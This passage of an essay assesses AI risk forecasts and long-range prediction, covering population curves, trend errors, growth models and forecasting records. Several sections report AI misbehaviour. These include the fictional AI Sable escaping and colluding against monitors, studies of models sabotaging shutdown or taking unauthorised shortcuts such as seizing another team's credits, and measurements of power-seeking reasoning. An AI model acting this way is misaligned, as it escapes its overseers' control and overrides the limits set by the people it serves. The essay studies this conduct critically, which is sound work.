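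Kraus's main reason for hope is that people could use AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. In their online supplement, they add that humans can't tell which proposed solutions are correct. The second reply seems too strong. Researchers often can't say whether a proposal will work, but they can sometimes show that it fails, and discarding bad proposals is progress. They would find it much harder to be confident that a proposal has no undiscovered flaws.

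Kraus considers whether a misaligned AI would win by looking at the book's fictional AI, Sable. Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic from a biology laboratory and later invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Better security could block several of these steps, and other AIs could watch for signs of a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the other AIs might collude with it, since nobody would know how to keep them on humanity's side either. Quirk also defends the book by arguing that a superintelligence would have many ways to win and need only one to work. This is a good reason not to be reassured by faults in the story. However, a single precaution, such as monitoring the computers that AIs run on, could block many of those ways at once.

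Finally, Kraus questions the story's account of the years before superintelligence. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis as soon as its training ends, yet its makers do no serious safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI when the plague begins. Kraus found it implausible that society would be so inattentive by the time AI was so capable. An Anthropic mathematician has since used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. By then, OpenAI had cancelled a launch because of poor results on alignment tests, and researchers had publicly resigned over safety. The real world has therefore departed from the story, although Yudkowsky and Soares never presented its details as easy calls.

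They reply more broadly that alignment methods have to work the first time anyone applies them to an AI that could kill everyone. They compare testing these methods on weaker AIs to testing a spacecraft only on Earth before sending it to Mars. Kraus objects that they don't explain why the boundary between the two kinds of AI is so sharp. Each generation could be a fairly good guide to the next if abilities grow gradually, but earlier tests could mislead if abilities jump, as human intelligence did when our ancestors' brains grew.

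Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has a similar reservation. According to *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, he considers the book's first two parts the best explanation of the basic risk for a general audience. But he expects that, before superintelligence arrives, the world will change in ways that could affect whether everyone dies. His doubts deserve extra weight because he takes the danger seriously.

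Reviewers also disagree about how much certainty the book needs. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* defends the book by arguing that its thesis is that everyone will die, not that readers should give this a probability above 90%. The distinction is real but doesn't help much, since asserting something without qualification implies that it is very likely. Yudkowsky also told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. To be that sure, Yudkowsky would have to be about 99.8% sure at each of three steps: that alignment will fail, that the AI will win, and that nothing beforehand will prevent it. This leaves out the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence in Roose's lifetime.

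In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, one participant argued that nobody could be more than 90% confident that a race to superintelligence would end well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answered that the chance given in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* is much higher than 10%, and that he had been criticising that stronger claim. Quirk thinks people shouldn't build superintelligence whether the chance of ruin is 10%, 50% or 90%.

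### Do trained models pursue convergent aims?

Some early experiments suggested that language models resist being switched off. A 2025 study found high rates of shutdown sabotage among models working on simple maths tasks. Follow-up analysis attributed much of the sabotage to unclear instructions. A model told both to finish its task and to allow a shutdown may misjudge which instruction matters more.

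*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tried to avoid this problem by giving ten models seven realistic office tasks on a computer, each with an approved method and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud budget is about to run out. The model can cut costs and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without permission. Other shortcuts included disabling a shutdown control and using a more powerful account. Each task had eight versions, and each model ran every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

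The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Each model had only 168 runs, so the true rate for those two could still be as high as about 1.8% on tasks like these.

By comparing versions of the same task, the researchers could see what made shortcuts more common:

- When the approved method couldn't succeed, the rate rose from 1.9% to 17.6%.
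- When the model had permission to take the shortcut, the rate was about 8% if the shortcut was useful and about 0.5% if it was useless.
- Telling the model that success was critical made no difference.

These results support a modest form of instrumental convergence. The models were more likely to break rules when doing so helped them finish the job. In most of the cases the researchers reviewed, the model had tried the approved method first. When GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, it took them from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a follow-up with the Gemini models, a policy reminder reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18.

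But the models were serving goals that users had given them for a short task, so the experiment doesn't show that they were seeking power for later use or that AIs with different final goals would all seek it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, and some may have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested but didn't say so.

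Whether training makes such behaviour more common is a separate question. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) examined OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. The model was trained first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks answers, such as solutions to maths problems, and rewards correct ones. If rewarding success leads models to seek power, this last stage is a natural place to look for the effect.

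The researchers gave 16 versions of the model the same 76 written scenarios. In one, an AI is organising a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. The model had to say what the AI would do, including any steps that humans might not notice. Another AI then judged whether each answer showed reasoning such as deception or avoiding shutdown.

| Stage of training | Answers showing such reasoning |
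|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate of power-seeking answers rose and then fell below where it had started, so a researcher who stopped at step 200 would have reported an increase. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell, from 35.5% before the later training stages to 22.4% at the end. More training of this kind therefore doesn't always produce more power-seeking answers.

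Alparslan and colleagues advise caution about the exact rates, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of the answers. The experiment also tested what models wrote, not what they did. Fewer answers about pretending to be aligned could mean that the model had become less inclined to pretend, or only less inclined to write about it. Training that rewards correct maths answers gives a model little reason to gather resources, so training an AI to run a company for a year might have a different effect.

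### Consistent goals or a hot mess

Endpoint predictions assume that an agent keeps aiming at the same result. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI errors are consistent in this way. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the total error into bias, which comes from consistently giving the same wrong answer, and variance, which comes from answers that differ between attempts. Errors from a misaligned goal would show up as bias.

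The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed desire to survive.

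Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would weaken the case that the outcome is easy to predict, because nobody can tell where an agent will end up if it keeps changing direction.

The study's measure of incoherence, though, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more reliable. Suppose an older model has a total error of 0.40, half of it from variance, and a newer one has a total error of 0.10, 80% of it from variance. The newer model counts as less coherent, even though variance has fallen from 0.20 to 0.08 and bias from 0.20 to 0.02. The models in the study are also far weaker than today's best, which can stay on course through long projects. The results give a reason to doubt that intelligence automatically brings a single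 consistent goal, but they don't show that a superintelligence would lack one.

### An entity that nobody designed

Each of Bostrom's grounds for prediction is weaker if the agent is an emergent AI entity of the kind some chatbot users believe is awakening. Nobody would have designed such an entity, so its aims couldn't be inferred from a designer's intentions. Knowing what the companies intend for their chatbots wouldn't help, since believers say the entity has aims of its own.

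A language model's supposed personality comes from the writing of millions of people and from whatever a particular user has typed, so it has no single human template. The model can continue a conversation as a gentle sage or as a resentful prisoner, and nobody can say which character's motives, if either's, a forecaster should predict.

Instrumental convergence might still apply, but only to an entity that had lasting goals and could plan for them. Hägele and colleagues argue that language models are not optimisers before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train them to act like optimisers. If an entity without stable aims appeared inside a chatbot, there would be no reason to expect it to seek power. It is also unclear what survival would mean for such an entity. It could mean preserving the model's weights, one conversation, or a style of talking that many models can imitate.

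Chatbot messages that move users to repost them will become more common than messages that don't, just as chain letters spread by persuading people to copy them. A forecaster can therefore predict that such messages will circulate as long as people find them compelling. Believers may see this spread as a sign that something wants to survive, but messages can spread without any such desire, and their spread doesn't show whether an awakened being exists or what it would do.

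## What a trend line can support

Many forecasts about AI measure how fast some quantity has grown, such as the computing power that companies use to train their models, and extend the line. They don't depend on any theory of what a machine would want. Popper accepted that people can use a trend, provided they can explain what keeps it going. In 1960, three researchers fitted a curve to world population, and their forecast did well for thirty years but badly afterwards.

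### A curve with an end date

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a paper by Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for a single curve that would fit them all. Among fruit flies in a bottle, crowding slows growth. The three researchers proposed that people do the opposite because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population finds more ways to keep its members alive, so it grows at a faster rate. Their fitted equation for the number of people N in year t was:

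N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and N approaches infinity. The .87 falls in mid-November. According to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026), the date was uncertain by about five and a half years either way, and von Foerster picked a memorable day within that range. That day, Friday 13 November 2026, would have been his 115th birthday. Although he didn't expect an infinite number of people, he wanted to show, in a way people would notice, that a population growing at an ever faster rate is heading for trouble, as Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) explained.

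The end date follows from the link between population and growth rate. In exponential growth, a population grows by the same percentage every year, so each doubling takes equally long and the number never becomes infinite. In von Foerster's model the percentage rises as the population does. Because 0.99 is so close to 1, the model is nearly the same as

dN/dt = aN²

where a is a constant. The quantity 1/N then changes at the rate −(1/N²) × dN/dt, which equals −a. In other words, 1/N falls by the same amount every year. Anything that starts above zero and falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a date that anyone can calculate, and N is infinite when 1/N is zero. From a starting population N₁, this takes 1/(aN₁) years.

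With the constant from 1960, a population of 3 billion would become infinite in about 60 years. It would take 30 years to double to 6 billion, 15 more to reach 12 billion, then 7.5, and so on, and the infinite series of intervals adds up to 60 years. The population also becomes infinite by a finite date if the growth rate rises with any other positive power of N, although the intervals then shrink by a different ratio. Faster-than-exponential growth does not always have such an end date. If the growth rate rose by one percentage point per century regardless of N, the population would eventually exceed any exponential curve but would never become infinite.

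The table compares the equation's values on 1 January of each year with rounded estimates of the real population.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For 12 November 2026, one day before the end, the equation gives about 60 trillion people. About 8.3 billion were alive.

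### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

Scientists wrote to *Science* to call the forecast "manifestly absurd", as Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts. Demographers pointed out that the time a population takes to double can't keep shrinking, if only because a pregnancy lasts nine months. They were right that the curve had to fail, but no one could use this argument to work out when it would.

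For decades the curve did better than its critics. The population was above the curve in 1975, when the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 article in the same journal was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in his *Papers on World Population*). In an October 2026 essay for *Science*, the economist Javier Birchenall wrote that the curve had consistently beaten conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s (quoted in Nautilus, *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity*, 2026). In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (2010), the mathematician Brad Willms found that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the end date, but that by 2010 the data no longer supported the model.

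Sources differ on when the curve failed. The historian Alan MacEachern puts it at about 1993, according to the Nigerian Tribune's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026). Birchenall says the figures made sense until around the 1980s (IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026)), and Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* gives a date of about 2000. The date depends partly on whether one looks at the total population or its growth rate. The annual growth rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The curve required only about 1.6% that year but 2.1% by 1980, when the real rate had dropped to about 1.8%. The total stayed ahead of the curve until the early 1990s only because of the fast growth in earlier years. Anyone who checked only the total would have learned more than a decade late that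 the pattern had broken.

The pattern broke because most of the growth had come from keeping children alive. Sanitation, better food and an understanding of germs cut child mortality, but once most children survive, further cuts add little growth. Parents also tend to have fewer children when they expect them to live. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, interviewed in the Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, thinks the curve may still have captured something real. Larger populations may well produce more knowledge, which helps more people survive. That process could not speed up growth for ever, because women can have only so many children and most people want about two.

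The pattern also covered less of history than the 1960 paper assumed. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) refitted the curve with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that it held only from about 1700 to 2000. He attributes its start to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Before 1700, the population grew more slowly, along a curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. If that earlier trend had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today. Population growth rose above its previous trend around 1700 and fell below the new one around 2000, and the earlier figures did not give a date for either break.

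Yakovenko's own forecast is also risky. His refitted curve reaches infinity in 2030, and he replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion that year, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. Estimates for November 2026 already exceed that peak, at about 8.3 billion, although he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than those of the United Nations (UN). The decline is harder to accept, because deaths would have to exceed births by an average of about 75 million a year, whereas births now exceed deaths by roughly 70 million. His formula makes the fall a mirror image of the rise, but nothing known about births and deaths requires that. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

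Yakovenko organised a conference in Vienna for 12 and 13 November 2026 on the sense and nonsense of predicting the end of the world, according to the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that many attendees laughed at the old forecast, but they also discussed superintelligent computers and whether a warning can help prevent what it describes. Warnings about acid rain and the ozone layer helped because they came with evidence of damage and a way to stop it. There is less reason to credit warnings about population. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that birth rates would probably have fallen even without the coercive policies that fear of overpopulation encouraged in China and India.

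Birchenall applies the same caution to AI. He says that present rates of progress may be real and important without making ever faster growth inevitable.

### How forecast errors grow

Von Foerster's margin of error, five and a half years on either side of his date, reflected how closely the curve fitted past data but left out the chance that the pattern would stop. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimated forecast errors more directly. They made forecasts from old price records, using only the figures available at each date, and compared them with the prices that followed.

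The records covered products as varied as transistors, solar panels and polyester fibre. Many such products get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year. This generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Farmer and Lafond treated the logarithm of the cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the logarithm changes by a steady amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n. A shock doesn't wear off. If a shortage makes solar panels 20% dearer this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. Shocks therefore pile up, and the forecast becomes less accurate as the horizon lengthens. For a forecast h years ahead that uses the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error in the logarithm is approximately

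K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The h inside the brackets comes from accumulated shocks. The h²/m comes from uncertainty about the drift, because a small mistake in the slope of a line becomes a large one far along it. The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) allows for the fact that the forecaster also has to estimate K, and it matters mainly when the record is short.

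Take an invented product whose cost has fallen by 10% a year for 20 years, with K = 0.15.

| Horizon | Forecast cost, as a share of today's | Typical error: too high or too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 1.18 |
| 5 years | 59% | 1.49 |
| 10 years | 35% | 1.85 |
| 20 years | 12% | 2.73 |

At 20 years, a typical error in either direction puts the cost between about 4% and 33% of today's. The range is wide, but even the top of it would be a large fall, so the trend is still useful to a buyer. At that horizon, uncertainty about the slope contributes as much to the error as all the accumulated shocks, and it contributes more whenever a forecast covers more years than its data.

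Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 test forecasts up to 20 years ahead, and the errors grew about as their model implies once they allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs. Using this method, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Forecasts based on how much of a product manufacturers had made were only slightly more accurate than this method in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017).

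The test somewhat favored trends, however. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, because the costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster at the start of the record couldn't have known which ones to drop. The measured errors therefore apply to technologies that turned out to improve, and someone who bets on a new technology also runs the risk that it won't improve.

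### Three trends in AI

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation METR measured how long a task AI models can complete. They established how long skilled people need for 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to models released since 2019. They then estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, it was about 50 minutes. The length for leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months since 2024.

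In the 21 months from that study to December 2026, the slower, seven-month rate would raise 50 minutes to nearly seven hours, and the faster rate would raise it to about 32 hours. Today's strongest models can do a full day's programming or more, so the seven-month trend has predicted progress well and, if anything, underestimated it.

Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough idea of how much further the line can be extended. They found that technologies that improve quickly also have larger shocks. If task length behaves like the costs in their data, its fast growth implies a K of about 0.92. With six years of data and a horizon of five years, the typical error is then a factor of about 37. The seven-month trend reaches 317 hours, or about two months of full-time work, in early 2030. A typical error either way gives a range from nine hours to almost six years of work, and models have apparently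 reached the bottom of this range already. Task length isn't a cost, and nobody has tested the formula on it, so these figures are only an illustration. But a forecaster who reads a single number off the line for 2030 ignores most of the uncertainty.

The unit of measurement is also a problem. Farmer and Lafond complain that the price of a television is hard to compare across decades because televisions have improved so much. Hours of work are similarly hard to compare. Researchers mostly test models on tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. An eight-hour task like this differs from a normal day at the office, where people interrupt each other and nobody has written down what success means.

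In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the number of calculations used to train leading AI models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Companies publish few figures, so outsiders infer much of the data from chips, training times and budgets.

Popper's test of a trend is to ask what would stop it, and a clear answer here is cost. Epoch AI's researchers also estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models was rising about 2.4-fold a year. If a training run cost $100 million in 2024 and that rate continued, a single run would cost more than the world produces in a year by about 2040. The cost trend must slow before then.

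**Chip supply.** Some of this slowing has already happened. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Someone who extended the 2023 rate to the middle of 2026 would have expected quarterly sales to grow about 88-fold in two and a half years. At the later rate, they grew about tenfold. The forecast would have been nearly nine times too high, even though doubling every nine months is still very fast for an industry that has to build factories.

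While chip sales slowed over those two and a half years, AI models went from writing short programs to working for hours on their own. Better training methods can get more out of each calculation, so a forecaster can't infer AI's progress from the number of chips, whether its growth is speeding up or slowing down.

### From a measured quantity to its effects

Extending a trend line can predict how much something will grow, but not how that growth will affect the world. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and 1980s. He was right that the population would keep growing quickly, and it rose from about 3.5 billion to 5.3 billion by 1990. But predicting famine also required a forecast of food production, which the population trend couldn't provide. Farmers raised their yields faster than the population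 grew, and famine on that scale did not follow. Von Foerster, whose population curve was far more extreme, had correctly expected technology to keep people fed.

Forecasts about AI often contain several such steps. More chips have to lead to models that do better on tests, those models have to do better at real jobs, and that better work has to lead to some large change in the economy or in who holds power. Each step needs its own evidence. If a forecaster gives each of these three steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, the chance of the final effect by that route is only about 51%, even if the growth in chips is certain.

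For the example claim about a superintelligence that will decide the course of history, trends are mainly useful for judging part (a), whether AI will beat leading specialists at 95 of 100 kinds of cognitive work by the end of 2035. Rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete makes that more likely, although the evidence comes mostly from software tasks and the panel's list would also include negotiation. Part (b) concerns whether parliaments will be able to overrule AI systems in 2045, which trends in computing power don't show. Trends are even less useful for judging part (c), because a trend in what people have done doesn't show what they are able to do.

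### Economic models of explosive growth

Some economists try to calculate AI's effect on the world. They usually define explosive growth as world output growing by 30% or more a year, about ten times the recent rate. The economy would double in 2.6 years at 30% growth, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

The argument starts from the same feedback as von Foerster's curve. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that, for most of history, more people produced more inventions, which made it possible to feed more people. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a model of accelerating growth, with random shocks, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he reported that the model's median date for infinite output was 2047, though he didn't take the infinity literally either.

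The feedback weakened when richer families stopped having more children. Since then, extra output has no longer turned into extra people who could invent things. AI could restore the link, because a company can spend its income on more chips and run more copies of an AI researcher on them, without the twenty years it takes a person to grow up.

A simple model shows what the result depends on. Let A be the level of technology and R the amount of research effort, and suppose that

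dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^φ

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and φ measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier (above zero) or harder (below zero). If AI systems do all the research and their effective number rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes dA/dt = c × A^(λ+φ), with a different constant. When λ + φ is greater than 1, technology in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date, as population did in the 1960 projection. When the sum equals 1, growth is exponential, and when it is smaller, the growth rate falls over time.

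With λ = 0.8 and φ = 0.5, for instance, the growth rate rises by 23% each time technology doubles. If φ is −0.5 instead, the growth rate falls by 38% with each doubling. The forecast of an explosion therefore depends on φ, which economists find hard to measure.

There is evidence that discoveries get harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This makes a low φ more plausible but doesn't rule out an explosion. The simple model leaves out that companies could spend their growing income on chips, which would add researchers even if each discovery were harder than the last.

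A different objection concerns work that AI can't speed up. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Suppose AI takes over 80% of the work that goes into every product, at no cost, and people still have to do the other 20%. Even if everyone moves into the remaining jobs, output can rise only fivefold. After that, until AI takes over more of those jobs, output can grow no faster than people get better at them. Clinical trials may be hard for AI to speed up because they involve long waits.

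Believers in explosive growth can reply that a sufficiently capable AI, with robots, would do the last 20% too. The disagreement is then about how much work AI will be able to do and how soon, which is an assumption in the growth model. This also explains why the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is so different. He estimated that AI would profitably take over nearly 5% of the economy's tasks within ten years and cut their costs by about 14% on average. Multiplying the two gives a rise in productivity of about 0.7% over the decade. His low figure depends on AI remaining suited to roughly the tasks that researchers thought it could do in 2024. That is also an extrapolation, of a flat line, and models have since learned to do jobs that were well beyond them then.

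Erdil and Besiroglu, who later co-founded Mechanize, reviewed nine objections in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human workers, but that nobody should yet be highly confident of it. That seems about right, but it depends on AI being able to replace workers that broadly.

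The planet's limits rule out the infinite growth in these models, but growth could still change most people's lives before it stops. Demographers correctly said that von Foerster's curve could not continue for ever, yet the population still more than doubled after 1960. An economy that grew by 30% a year for a decade would end up almost 14 times as large.

The growth rate is a better early sign than the total, as it was for population. An economy can't go from 3% to 30% growth without passing through the rates in between, although it could do so quickly. Someone who expects explosive growth by 2040 could therefore make a shorter-term forecast, such as a 60% chance that world output will grow by at least 8% in some year before 2036. World output has not grown that fast in any year since at least 1960, so a sceptic would give a much lower probability. Both forecasts could be scored within ten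 years.

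## The track record of long-range forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast about 2045 yet, but people have made forecasts that far ahead for over a century, and many of the target dates have passed. Scoring them is hard. Published scores for Ray Kurzweil's predictions alone range from 7% to 86% correct, depending on which predictions scorers picked and how strictly they read them. The most useful evidence comes from a study in which forecasters gave probabilities for questions with fixed wording.

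### Nuclear weapons and borders

Tetlock and colleagues asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons. The last forecast period ended in 2022. Four of the 13 and 11 of the 34 specialised in the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. The 1997 group also estimated how likely various borders were to change. A change counted if a region broke away and at least one other state recognised it, or if neighbours redrew a border by force or negotiation. Nine of the 34 specialised in such disputes.

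Over 25 years, change occurred in 5 of the 42 nuclear cases (12%) and 9 of the 40 border cases (23%). Someone who answered "no change" every time would have been right in most cases, so forecasters could show skill only by identifying the cases that would change.

The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The third column is the score a forecaster would get by giving every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that changed. That score is a demanding standard because nobody could have known the share in advance.

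| Subject and horizon | Cases that changed | Same probability for all | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

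Across all three horizons, the proliferation specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. On borders, the specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The proliferation specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that declared nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to countries that did not. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%, so the specialists were better at telling the two groups apart, not simply more alarmed. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring nuclear weapons and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

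In a 2015 passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and occasional lucky guesses. The 25-year results are some evidence that people can, at least on some subjects. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helped people forecast nuclear proliferation because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas no comparable science explains why countries break up. If so, specialists may be better at forecasting AI chip production than government responses to AI.

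The evidence is thin, however. The five nuclear changes involved only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both years. Anyone who understood those three cases would have looked like an excellent forecaster. Participants spent about a minute on each country. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they concede that the period was fairly calm.

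Participants could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and the researchers told them to round to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of judgments were zero. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk over 25 years.

The question most like those about superintelligence concerned nuclear war, because no country had used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of such use within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007. One outcome isn't enough to tell whether they judged the risk well or were lucky. The two groups' forecasts for the hundred years to 2097 were almost the same, at 40% and 42%, so the specialists'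 better score so far doesn't help anyone choose between them.

### Technology forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the panel wonder what the two men had been thinking. About 45 of the hundred had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate.

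The forecasts the panel rated best included satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes and the pervasive use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation for months at a time and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the forecasts to come true. The wording is ambiguous, but his reading fits the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they offered odds of up to 5 to 1 in favour, or 83%. They must have thought the main hundred were more likely than that. Giving each of the hundred a 90% chance would produce a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from giving each a 50% chance.

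We can't tell whether 45% is a good result, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely they thought the same innovations were. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. But businesses were already using computers in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener needed only to predict that many more would do so. We shouldn't expect forecasts about superintelligence to be 80% accurate just because it involves computers.

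Older predictions did no better overall. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts in a technology predicted it no better than other people did. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

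In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. They also found that technologies arrived earlier than forecast about as often as later, which is surprising given how often people accuse futurists of expecting technologies too soon.

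Carie Mullins, one of the team, wrote a longer account of the research for the US Department of Defense in 2012. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that methods based on quantitative trends predicted timing better than people's opinions did. This may be partly because those methods were used on easier subjects, since forecasters can extend a trend only if someone has already measured it.

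Mullins later scored another collection of forecasts for Open Philanthropy, all with horizons of at least ten years. She treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to some odd results. In 1975, for example, someone forecast which antennas the deep-space stations in California, Spain and Australia would have in 1985. Mullins marked this wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. She judged the forecasts' difficulty by comparing them with random guesses about timing. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, found that comparison unconvincing and advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

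The record looks better for military technology. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, assessed forecasts that several authors made in the 1990s about 2020, and called their accuracy "respectably high". Armed forces often take decades to develop and replace equipment, which may make their technology easier to predict than consumer products. Kott and Perconti also warn that researchers can't compare results from different groups if each group scores forecasts differently.

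### Three science fiction writers

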